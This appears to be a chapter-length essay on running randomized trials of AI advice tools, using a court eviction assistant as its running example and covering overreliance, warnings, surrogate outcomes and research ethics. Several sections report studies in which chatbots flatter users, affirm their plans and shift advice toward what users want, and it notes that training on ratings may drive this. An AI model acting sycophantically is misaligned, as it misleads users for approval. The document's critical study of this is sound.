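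Contacting a lawyer less often is also ambiguous, because the chatbot may have solved the tenant's problem or given false reassurance. Lawyers who don't know which arm each tenant was in can read the case files and mark the tenants who clearly needed urgent help. Researchers can then compare how many tenants in each arm needed that help and didn't get it in time.

Transcripts can show how the harm happened. Researchers should review a random sample to estimate the overall rate of wrong advice, along with the conversations of every tenant who suffered a severe loss. The reviewers should judge the advice from the facts available at the time, without knowing how the case ended, because a mistake looks more obvious after someone has lost her home. They can then compare each transcript with what the tenant filed.

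Records of how people use AI advice can reveal overreliance that final results miss. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people used an LLM for tasks such as planning a trip, with false information planted in its answers. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped understanding the task first. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

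Planting errors makes overreliance easy to measure. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians got ChatGPT suggestions that were either error-free or deliberately flawed. Those who got flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse about the diagnosis, although all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. But nobody should plant errors in advice to a tenant facing eviction, so a field trial has to rely on naturally occurring errors, which may be few. If 477 of the 795 people in the offer arm use the assistant and 10% of those users get wrong advice, only about 48 people can be used to measure overreliance. If 34 of them follow the advice, the 95% interval for the overreliance rate runs from about 57% to 82%. A vignette experiment with planted errors, run alongside the trial, would measure overreliance more precisely, but on invented problems.

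### Testing warnings and expressed uncertainty

Warning people that AI advice can be wrong is an obvious remedy, and researchers should test it as they would any other treatment. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases and then showed them advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with their diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the standard warning and 15.9% of the time with it. The interval for the difference is wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction. The students also rarely followed the advice, so a warning could prevent few changes, whereas laypeople may follow such advice more often.

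Longer warnings can lower people's trust in LLMs. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), Zhou, Tu and colleagues showed some of their 500 participants a series of cards about the risks of LLMs, and the rest only a generic disclaimer. Average trust in LLMs for health information was 2.73 out of 5 with the cards and 3.13 without. But the cards didn't detectably change people's confidence in deciding when to rely on an LLM. Many participants wrote that they would verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. The study didn't measure whether the cards made people less likely to follow bad advice.

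A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself. Earlier research reviewed in *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that first-person statements of uncertainty can reduce reliance on an LLM's answers, and that sources can help people reject wrong ones. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that they got better at spotting errors. In the same study, marking uncertainty about how parts of the answer related to each other led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches, perhaps because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

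A good test of warnings would randomly assign chatbot users to different versions and measure how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose 90% of the advice is right, following right advice gains a user $200, following wrong advice costs a user $2,500, and ignoring advice changes nothing.

| Version (invented results) | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Average effect per user |
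| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 80% | 70% | −$31 |
| "AI can make mistakes" | 65% | 55% | −$21 |
| Doubt about a particular point, and how to check it | 78% | 35% | +$53 |

The general warning makes people follow less advice, both right and wrong, so it helps here only because mistakes are so expensive. If a mistake cost $500, the same warning would lower the average gain from $109 to about $90. The specific warning mostly stops people from following wrong advice, so it helps at either cost.

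Detecting a fall in overreliance from 70% to 35% takes about 28 people with wrong advice in each group, or 280 users per group if a tenth of the advice is wrong. For the comparison to be fair, the warning must not change who gets wrong advice. Researchers can ensure this by having reviewers grade the first answer and showing the warning only after that answer. If the warning gives the court clerk's phone number, researchers should also count the calls, because a warning that works by sending tenants to the clerk will work only where the clerk's office answers the phone.

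## Why satisfied users may be no better off

A large trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, shows that people can be sincerely pleased with advice that has left them no better off. Asking users whether the advice helped is far cheaper than grading transcripts and following people for months, but it may not reveal whether they benefited.

### The UK trial of personal advice

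Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about a problem in that area, then talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A computer assigned 2,046 of them to get advice about the problem from one of eight versions of the chatbot. The other 256, the control group, talked with it about their hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

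| Outcome | Advice compared with hobby chat | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% against 59.5% | 10 to 22 points more |
| Well-being straight after the conversation | 0.09 lower | 0.15 to 0.03 lower |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | 0.02 lower | 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher |

The control group had advice to follow because the chatbot kept making suggestions about hobbies too. The well-being score combines questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life. One unit of the score is roughly one standard deviation.

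The early dip is small and not very surprising, since discussing a failing relationship for 20 minutes is less pleasant than discussing gardening. It had disappeared by the follow-up. Given the last interval, advice probably didn't improve average well-being by more than a trivial amount compared with a chat about hobbies. The average also doesn't seem to hide a group that got much worse, since about 6% to 8% of participants in every version developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above the clinical threshold.

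However, everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. A broad well-being score could also miss a narrow benefit, such as a better job application. The 75.6% figure is self-reported and may be too high.

### Asking whether the advice helped

At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues also asked people to answer, on a five-point scale, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Among those who got advice on a personal problem, people who said they had followed it gave answers 1.00 point higher than people who hadn't. Without a control group, this would have looked like good evidence that the advice worked.

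In the hobby group, the gap was 0.98 points. Followers' well-being had also improved more than non-followers' in both groups, if anything by a larger margin in the hobby group.

Nobody assigned people to follow the advice, so those who did may have been more willing to make changes in their lives and would have improved anyway. They may have reported feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it. Or acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, in which case their answers would be true. Luettgau and colleagues raise all three possibilities and can't separate them. Even if the answers were true, a developer who saw only the advice group would credit the chatbot's handling of personal problems, when people who had a conversation about hobbies gave the same answers.

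Users who are asked whether the advice made them feel better know how they feel but can only guess at the cause. It is better to ask everyone in both arms something like "How stressed have you been this week?" and use the random assignment to tell whether the advice made a difference.

### Problems that ease by themselves

A user's guess at how much the advice helped will usually be too generous, because people tend to seek advice when a problem is at its worst, and many problems then ease without help, as depression did among people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial. Suppose 100 people rate their stress at 8 out of 10 on the day they consult a chatbot. Three weeks later the average is 5, because arguments have ended and test results have come back. If the average would have been 5 without the chatbot, the advice did not reduce their average stress. Many of these people will still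 credit the conversation, because they feel much better than they did on the day they asked.

### Being agreed with

People also like advice that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people recalled a conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot. Half got a sycophantic version that affirmed what they had done, and half got one that disapproved. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

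| Rating | Effect of the sycophantic version | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| Was in the right in the conflict | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willing to apologize or otherwise make amends | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |

If a company chose between these versions by user ratings, it would pick the one that left people less willing to make amends. Users don't seem to notice this, so they can't easily correct for it. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. The sycophantic models tended to use neutral, academic language and rarely told people outright that they were right.

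The experiment is stronger evidence that people like agreement than that agreement harmed them. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do about their real conflicts, not what they did. It is also unknown who was in the wrong. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The other chatbot expressed disapproval, so part of the difference may come from people who left that conversation feeling unduly guilty.

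Later experiments support this last doubt. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) mostly compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

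### Being heard

In the main trial in that set, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, many of which involved a questionable plan, such as ending a friendship. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral one.

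These good feelings did not detectably carry over into the rest of participants' lives. The sycophantic group felt no more understood by other people than the neutral group did, and the groups did not differ in emotional well-being. The sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with its social life (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though it spent about as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this difference needs to be tested in a second trial.

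Another experiment in the same paper suggests why people like such a chatbot. Each of 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

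The pleasure of being heard can also fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager to form a relationship and others cold and formal. On a 100-point scale, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They also became more attached to the warm versions and felt sadder when conversations ended. After a month, the warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05).

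The helpfulness rating in this trial was less misleading. People found the warm versions more likeable but not more helpful, with a difference in helpfulness of 0.2 points and an interval from −1.9 to 2.3. Researchers still can't rely on asking about helpfulness instead of enjoyment, because people in the three-week trial rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful.

Ratings also depend on how many times people have used the AI. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a personalized or non-personalized AI on each of five days. Repeated use affected how useful they found the AI and how close they felt to it more than personalization did. Researchers should therefore compare ratings between arms after the same number of conversations.

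### Better ratings and the same decision

In another experiment, people strongly preferred an AI adviser to a human one, but neither adviser detectably changed what they did with real money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered about 420 people in a lottery for £97. Each person decided in advance how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, a third of them discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, a third with another participant, and a third with nobody.

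People rated the AI's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher in quality than human advisers' advice. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person advised by the AI would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person advised by a human about 74% of the time. People also found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

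Despite this null result, the AI may have made people somewhat less generous. The 95% interval for its effect compared with no advice, calculated from the published figures, runs from about £10 less to £1 more. The human advisers were strangers who wrote 65 words on average, compared with the AI's 525, so the result doesn't show that people prefer a chatbot to a friend or a lawyer.

The two kinds of adviser may have had similar effects because they recommended similar amounts. When they named a figure, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. But when Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it seems to have shifted its advice toward what each user already wanted. It affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. This makes it unlikely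 that sycophancy disappeared with GPT-4o, the model used in most of the earlier experiments.

The experiment shows that a very large difference in ratings can occur alongside little or no difference in behavior. It can't show that either adviser's help was bad, because there is no correct donation.

### Testing satisfaction as a surrogate

A court would like to use satisfaction as a surrogate for whether tenants keep their homes, because tenants can rate the eviction assistant on the day they use it, while the court must wait months to learn who kept a home. It isn't enough to show, as the usual argument does, that satisfied users do better than dissatisfied ones. An invented example shows why. A court randomly gives 1,000 tenants a plain version of the assistant and another 1,000 a sycophantic one.

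| Tenants who kept their homes | Plain version | Sycophantic version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied users | 300 of 500 (60%) | 384 of 800 (48%) |
| Dissatisfied users | 200 of 500 (40%) | 56 of 200 (28%) |
| All users | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |

With either version, satisfied users are 20 percentage points more likely to keep their homes than dissatisfied users. But 60 more tenants lose their homes with the version that satisfies more people. Satisfaction and keeping one's home could be correlated because tenants with strong cases get good news from the assistant and like it for that reason. The court can't infer from this correlation what will happen when a new version satisfies more people.

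Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogates such as blood pressure. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning trials, calls for evidence that people with better results on the surrogate do better on the outcome that matters, and that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on that outcome. A combined analysis of many randomized trials links treatments' effects on blood pressure to their effects on heart disease and deaths.

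To test satisfaction as a surrogate for the real outcome, researchers would collect every randomized comparison they can find with data on both. For each comparison, they would calculate the difference between the arms on each measure, then check how strongly the two sets of differences correlate. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* uses a German health institute's thresholds, under which a correlation of 0.7 or less is weak support for a surrogate and 0.85 or more is strong support.

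The trials in this section allow a crude first attempt.

| Randomized comparison | Users' opinion of the AI or its advice | Other outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal advice or hobby chat (Luettgau and colleagues) | No detectable difference | No detectable difference in later well-being |
| Advice with or without personal information (Luettgau and colleagues) | No detectable difference on average | Later well-being slightly better with it |
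| Sycophantic or disapproving AI (Cheng and colleagues) | Better for sycophantic | Less willing to make amends |
| Sycophantic or neutral AI (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Better for sycophantic | Slightly less satisfied with social life |
| Warm or cold AI (Kirk and colleagues) | Warm more likeable, no more helpful | No detectable difference in emotional health |
| AI or human adviser (Maier and colleagues) | Much better for AI | No detectable difference in donations |

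No row shows a better opinion alongside a detectably better outcome. This suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to outcomes, but the rows measure different outcomes, and several of these researchers tried to change how pleasant the AI was without changing its knowledge. If two versions differ mainly in accuracy, the more accurate one might please and help people more. A court that wants to use satisfaction to choose between versions needs evidence from versions that differ in the same ways as those it is considering.

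Testing whether satisfaction is a good surrogate for success also requires many comparisons between trial arms. If the effects on satisfaction and success had a correlation of 0.85, the 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.98 with six comparisons and from about 0.7 to 0.93 with 30. Each comparison should also be large. In a small trial, one arm may get more winnable cases by chance, which raises both its satisfaction and its success rate and makes satisfaction look like a better surrogate than it is.

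Few researchers can run 30 large trials, but technology companies routinely run randomized tests of their products. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) presents a method for using a company's past tests to choose which quick measure, or combination of measures, should guide new tests. *PROXIMA* (2026) adds that a quick measure should usually lead to the same launch decision as the long-term outcome would, and that it should work in every group of users. For the eviction assistant, satisfaction might be a fair guide among tenants who already know some housing law but a poor one among those who can't tell whether the advice is good.

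Even a surrogate that passes these tests can fail later. Once developers train a chatbot to get high ratings, it may learn to please people in ways that don't help them. Cheng and colleagues think that training on users' immediate reactions has probably made models more sycophantic. So researchers should keep measuring the real outcome in at least some trials, and check again whether satisfaction predicts it whenever a developer starts to train on satisfaction.

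### When feeling heard is the benefit

Someone could object that a tenant who loses her home, but who understood what was happening and felt taken seriously, has gained something that a count of nights at home leaves out. When Caspi and Rafkin asked tenants in Memphis why they valued a lawyer, more of them mentioned reduced stress than mentioned fighting the eviction in court. If dignity and feeling heard are good in themselves, then measuring them measures a benefit directly rather than through a surrogate.

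Feeling heard is worth measuring, but a general satisfaction score is a poor way to do it because it mixes feeling respected with liking the interface and relief at good news. Researchers should name feeling heard as a separate outcome before the trial starts, and ask people in both arms whether anyone, human or AI, listened to them and explained things clearly.

It is less clear how much being heard by a chatbot is worth. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal situation, either with a friend or relative or with an AI. Those asked about a friend or relative gave emotional support much more weight, while both groups valued practical information about equally. But most people who tried the three chatbots chose the one that made them feel understood, so people may value feeling understood by a chatbot more than they expect to.

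Dignity may also require honesty. A tenant might feel respected by an assistant that agrees with everything she says, then feel foolish in front of the judge. Researchers can check for this by surveying her again after the case ends and asking whether the assistant gave her a fair picture of her chances. If tenants with the assistant still feel better treated, and keep their homes as often as tenants in the other arm, the court has a good reason to offer it. If they keep their homes less often, the court shouldn't decide for them that feeling heard was worth it. It could describe both results to other tenants and ask which kind of help they would choose.

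## The ethics of withholding help and of giving untested help

To learn whether an assistant helps tenants keep their homes, a court has to offer it to some tenants and not to others. Many lawyers think it is wrong to make that choice by lottery, and some legal-aid offices have refused to take part in trials. Their objection amounts to this argument:

1. The help leaves people better off.
2. The provider has enough of it for everyone who asks.
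3. If there isn't enough, the provider can tell who needs it most.
4. So a lottery denies help to people who should have had it.

When help is assigned by lottery, the people who miss out lose nothing if the help doesn't work. If it works but is scarce, someone has to go without, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who, unless the provider can choose better.

### Whether the help works

A trial has equipoise when it is uncertain which arm is better for the participants. Medical researchers use this idea to justify assigning patients to treatments at random. An individual doctor may feel sure that her drug is better, so the usual test is whether well-informed experts disagree with each other.

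Lawyers often argue as if there were no uncertainty about whether legal help works. In Harvard Law School's *Overcoming obstacles to experiments in legal practice*, Greiner says people ask him how he can deprive someone of a lawyer in an eviction case, which assumes that the lawyer makes a difference. Before the Harvard unemployment trial, Greiner and Pattanayak knew of nobody who had thought an offer of representation could work against a client's interests. The trial then found that the offer clearly delayed cases and did not detectably increase wins.

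Some legal help clearly works. After Caspi and Rafkin's trial in Memphis, researchers planning another trial there could be fairly confident that lawyers help when there is rent money to apply for, but unsure whether they help otherwise. In the Massachusetts District Court trial, full representation by a lawyer kept many more tenants in their homes. Researchers who wanted to repeat that trial there could no longer justify it by uncertainty about whether lawyers help, and would have to point to a shortage of lawyers.

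Greiner also argues that if we don't know which option is better, randomizing a person does her no harm. This goes slightly too far, because one arm may turn out to be worse, and some people in it will then have come to harm. Equipoise means only that nobody could have told them beforehand which arm to choose.

### Whether there is enough for everyone

Critics compare assigning legal aid by lottery to randomizing parachutes on a crashing plane. Greiner responds that a lottery may be fair if there are too few parachutes (Vogt 2019, *Getting Random With Harvard A2J Lab's Greiner*). He adds that we know parachutes work, whereas nobody knows how much better people do with full representation by a lawyer than with self-help materials and a phone call.

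Legal aid is usually very scarce. In *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), an episode of Greiner's podcast *Proof Over Precedent*, Rafkin says the Memphis program could not have provided lawyers for the thousands of tenants facing eviction each month. A lottery was an equitable way to allocate the places, and it also made a credible evaluation possible.

Some providers still called randomization "heartless". When Greiner and Pattanayak asked why, they found that the trial had made providers more aware of people they were already turning away. One provider told them, "We can see the blood now." An office with too few lawyers can refuse callers in the first minute of a phone call, but in a trial, someone has to interview each caller and learn about her children and debts before the lottery sends her elsewhere.

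This is a good reply to the objection that the trial creates the refusals. But a caller who has told her story and then loses the lottery may be more disappointed than one who got a busy signal. Researchers can reduce this disappointment by keeping the interview short and quickly giving her the result and other numbers to call. In the Harvard trial, the students needed to know within 24 hours whether to offer representation.

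Scarcity justifies turning away only the people an office has no capacity to help. If an office can help 100 of 150 eligible callers, the comparison arm can have at most 50 people, even if 75 would give a more precise result.

Research can also make help scarcer. *Service Delivery, Resource Allocation, and Access to Justice* (Selbin, Charn and colleagues, 2012) reports that legal-aid lawyers objected to spending money on studies instead of clients. The lawyers also feared that a null result would help politicians who wanted to end their funding, which Congress had cut by a quarter in the early 1980s and by a third in 1996. Selbin and colleagues, themselves legal-aid lawyers and clinical professors, still want more such research because an office that must turn people away needs to know where its help matters most. The objection to the spending is reasonable when a trial takes many hours of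 lawyers' time. The political worry justifies reporting results carefully, including the range of effects the data can't rule out, but it doesn't justify continuing to give clients help that might be delaying their benefits.

### Whether lawyers can pick the right clients

A legal-aid lawyer might accept all this and still object that choosing cases is part of her job. If she can identify the tenants whose outcomes her help would change, a lottery wastes her time on the others.

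Greiner and Pattanayak propose to test this with double randomization. A first lottery puts each eligible person in a "lawyer-chooses" group or a "randomizer-chooses" group. The office picks its clients as usual from the lawyer-chooses group, while a second lottery picks them from the other. Researchers then compare the two groups' success rates, including the people who didn't get a lawyer.

Suppose each group has 500 tenants and 250 lawyers. In each group, 150 tenants would win with or without a lawyer, 150 would lose either way, and 200 would win only with a lawyer.

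| How the lawyers' clients are chosen (invented results) | Clients who win | All tenants who win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By lottery | 175 of 250 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| By lawyers who spot the cases they can change | 225 of 250 (90%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| By lawyers who prefer cases that look like winners | 207 of 250 (83%) | 207 of 500 (41%) |

The lawyers in the last row win more of their cases than lawyers with randomly chosen clients, and could sincerely believe that they choose well. But they give 150 of their 250 places to people who would have won anyway, so fewer tenants win overall than with a lottery, and an office can't detect this from its own win rate alone.

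Both groups must have the same number of lawyers, or the comparison will partly measure how much help each group got. Greiner and Pattanayak also note that lawyers may fight harder for clients they chose themselves. If the group whose clients were chosen by lawyers did better, it would be hard to tell whether the lawyers had chosen well or worked harder.

The Harvard trial offers weak evidence that it is hard to tell from a phone call who needs a lawyer. After each phone interview, the students rated the strength of the case, the caller's ability to help with it, and the time it would take to prepare. Adding these ratings to the statistical analysis didn't change the results or make them more precise, but the ratings were crude and the raters were students. In the District Court trial, by contrast, before the lottery the provider picked cases it thought it could turn around, and its help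 had a large effect.

That trial shows that an office can use its judgment and still randomize, as long as it screens people first and more of them pass than it can help. An office may also want to favor people with more at stake, such as a tenant with three children over a tenant with none. Researchers can give the tenant with children a better chance in the lottery, say 70% instead of 40%, and weight the results as in the Harvard trial.

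### When the help is software

A court can't plausibly claim that access to a chatbot is scarce. In 2023, Frank Bold, a Czech legal counseling center, let the public ask GPT-4 legal questions. According to *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), 1,252 users sent 3,847 queries in 12 weeks. Serving another thousand users would have cost little, so the center would have found it hard to defend a lottery for access on grounds of scarcity.

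AI advice becomes scarce again if people have to watch the software. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google medical chatbot, before seeing a doctor. Another doctor watched every conversation live. A clinic with two doctors to spare for this can offer only a few conversations a day, so it could fairly choose the patients by lottery.

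Without such a shortage, a trial of AI advice has to be justified mainly by equipoise. That is usually easy to establish, because a chatbot may be better or worse than a good leaflet. People who lose the lottery also give up less, since they can still use ChatGPT at home.

The more serious risk is to the people who get the assistant. In the eviction trial, 45% of the 795 tenants in the offer arm would use a chatbot only because of the offer. If 10% of these tenants get wrong advice and 70% of those follow it, the offer will lead about 25 people to act on bad advice. Some would have made the same mistake anyway, but the court can't excuse itself by saying that everyone uses chatbots, because these tenants wouldn't have used one without the offer. They may also have trusted this one because it came from a court.

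Before enrolling anyone, researchers should test the assistant on invented cases and drop it if it often gets deadlines wrong. Being unsure whether a tool helps doesn't justify giving people one with a known, dangerous fault.

### Designs that leave nobody without help

Researchers can often avoid a comparison arm that gets nothing.

| Design | What the comparison arm gets | When it suits | Main drawback |
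| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting list | The same help later | Long-lasting problems | Later help is useless after a deadline, and the comparison ends when everyone has the help |
| Encouragement | Freedom to use the tool, but no prompt to do so | Tools that anyone can already use | Needs a very large trial if the prompt changes few people's behavior |
| Two active arms | Another kind of help, such as a good leaflet | Urgent problems | Can't show whether either kind is better than nothing |
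| Staged rollout | The help later, when their court's turn comes | A service that can't start everywhere at once | Needs many courts, and may spread a harmful tool before the results are in |

A waiting list suited the trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, because symptoms of depression or anxiety often last for months. But some people on a waiting list put off looking for other help because they expect to get the chatbot, which can make it look more effective than it is.

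An encouragement design feels the least harsh because researchers don't have to refuse anyone access to the AI. However, researchers who persuade someone to use a chatbot share responsibility for its advice, just as they would if they had supplied the chatbot.

In a staged rollout, researchers should choose at random which courts go first, so that the most eager courts don't all start early. The plan should also let researchers halt the rollout if results in the first courts are bad.

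The best design for the eviction assistant is a trial with two active arms, so that both groups get some help. Every tenant would get a clear leaflet with their deadline and the phone number of a legal-aid office, and a randomly chosen half would also get the assistant. Greiner and colleagues did something similar in the Massachusetts eviction courts, where people without full representation by a lawyer could still get limited help.

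### Consent

Callers to the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau gave or refused consent before the lottery, so their result could not affect who refused. This kept the arms comparable.

It is less clear when people should sign up for the help itself. In some of Greiner's trials, clients signed an agreement before the lottery that took effect only if the legal-aid office signed too. The Memphis tenants signed after winning. Caspi says on *Proof Over Precedent* that signing beforehand might have increased uptake, but it might also have led tenants to think they already had a lawyer and stop looking for one. Greiner replies that he had worked through the wording several times with ethics boards to prevent this, but that one or two people still misunderstood.

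Tenants may make the same mistake about a chatbot. The consent form for the eviction assistant should say that it isn't a lawyer, that it can be wrong, and that using it doesn't stop the case or extend the deadline. Both arms should get this warning, since it also reminds tenants of the deadline. Tenants may also fear that refusing to take part will annoy the judge, so someone outside the court should ask them. Brodeur and colleagues similarly told patients that their decision wouldn't affect their care.

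The United States has no federal regulations specific to AI for institutional review boards (IRBs), the ethics committees that review research on people, according to CenterWatch's *Key Ways AI is Impacting IRB Review*. Universities have begun to write their own guidance. Under UCCS's *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026), researchers should tell participants which AI tools the study uses, what each one does, the privacy risks, and whether anyone will use the data to train future models. In the form in *New Form* (2025), which covers chatbots that are part of an intervention, Northeastern University asks researchers to explain the risks from bias and made-up answers.

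UMass Lowell's *IRB Guidance* also asks what a tool is for and what could happen if its output is wrong. The answers help determine whether the tool counts as a medical device. A chatbot that explains a clinic's opening hours probably doesn't, but one that treats depression may need to follow extra rules.

### Privacy and the abandoned asylum study

Collecting outcomes can be more dangerous than withholding help. Greiner and Pattanayak tried to set up a trial with a legal provider that helped people already in the United States decide whether to apply for asylum. The provider was willing, but screening each person took about a day of a lawyer's time, so screening twice as many people as it could represent would have needed a large grant.

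The researchers also had to find out whether people who lost the lottery ever applied for asylum. Some were undocumented and had no valid Social Security number, so the only way to check was to give the immigration authorities their names, dates of birth and possibly addresses. This could have started deportation proceedings, and people who had received nothing from the study would have faced its worst risk. The researchers gave up the trial.

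Chatbot transcripts create a similar danger for the people who do get help. A client's conversations with her lawyer are normally confidential, and courts usually can't force either of them to reveal what they said. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, note that chatbot conversations have no such protection. An immigration lawyer who reviewed transcripts for them objected that one of OpenAI's chatbots asked about overstayed visas, arrests and past deportations. A lawyer needs to know these things, but in a transcript they could become evidence against the user. A tenant might tell the eviction assistant about a relative who isn't on the lease, and her landlord's lawyer could request the transcript.

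Researchers should collect as little data as they can and decide beforehand who can read it. In the UK trial of personal advice, Luettgau and colleagues kept all chat records inside their own secure system and told participants this before they consented. In the Boston study, a hospital employee removed identifying details from every transcript by hand, and a researcher checked the transcripts again before Google received them.

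Participants should know the limits on deleting their data. The sample consent wording in UW-La Crosse's *IRB tipsheet AI in human subjects research* (2025) warns that nobody can remove an individual's anonymized answers once researchers have put them into ChatGPT. A promise that participants can withdraw their data at any time would then be false.

### People at higher risk

Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients because of their ethics board's restrictions, and patients with mental health complaints because nobody had tested AMIE on such complaints. They also enrolled only people whose records listed English as their main language. Two patients who had booked their appointments for something else revealed a pregnancy-related or mental health problem during the conversation. Screening at enrollment therefore isn't enough, and the study plan has to cover what happens when an excluded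 problem comes up during a conversation.

Excluding people at higher risk protects them during the trial but may leave them worse protected afterwards. For example, if a trial excludes pregnant patients and the clinic then adopts the chatbot, those patients will use it without any evidence that it is safe for them. It is better to start with people at lower risk, check the results, and then admit the others with closer supervision.

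### Rules on who may give legal advice

In most US states, anyone may explain the law in general, but only a licensed lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. For example, anyone may publish a leaflet stating that tenants have five days to answer, but a chatbot that reads a tenant's notice and tells her to file by Friday may be practicing law without a license, for which courts can fine or even jail people.

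Escher and colleagues turned 65 court decisions about unlicensed legal practice into test conversations and tried them on 23 chatbots. By their count, 58.4% of the responses contained legal advice that only a lawyer may give. The figure shows that most chatbots will give such advice, but not how often they do so in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the questions to elicit it.

The law is unsettled on whether software can practice law. In 1999, a federal court found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing documents such as wills, was practicing law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer now alleges that ChatGPT practiced law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool".

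Ethics approval doesn't settle whether the assistant is allowed to give legal advice, so researchers should ask the state's courts or bar authority for written permission before the trial. They could instead limit the assistant to general information, but they would then be testing something closer to an interactive leaflet, and a null result would be little evidence about legal advice. Or a lawyer could review each answer, but then lawyers' time would again limit how many people get help, and the trial would test the lawyer along with the AI.

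### How safeguards change the treatment

Any safeguard becomes part of what the trial tests. In the UK trial, a second AI model checked each message before the participant saw it, and the chatbot replaced any message flagged as harmful. Luettgau and colleagues later reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged that 0.09% of all chatbot messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

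The filter can't have affected the average well-being score much. If each of those 22 people had lost a standard deviation of well-being, the average would have fallen by only about 0.01 standard deviations. But the filter removed the messages most likely to cause rare, severe harm, so the trial can't show how often unfiltered GPT-4o would cause such harm. Luettgau and colleagues warn against concluding that AI advice is generally safe. The 0.09% figure may also be too low, because they looked for harmful advice only among the messages the filter had caught.

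Human safeguards have a larger effect. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff in the Therabot trial stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected inappropriate responses from the chatbot 13 times. A company that released the chatbot without those staff would be offering a different treatment from the one tested. And if staff watch only the chatbot arm, a phone call from staff that prevents a suicide attempt will count as a success for the chatbot. Researchers can avoid this by giving both arms the same regular safety questionnaire and the same response to worrying answers.

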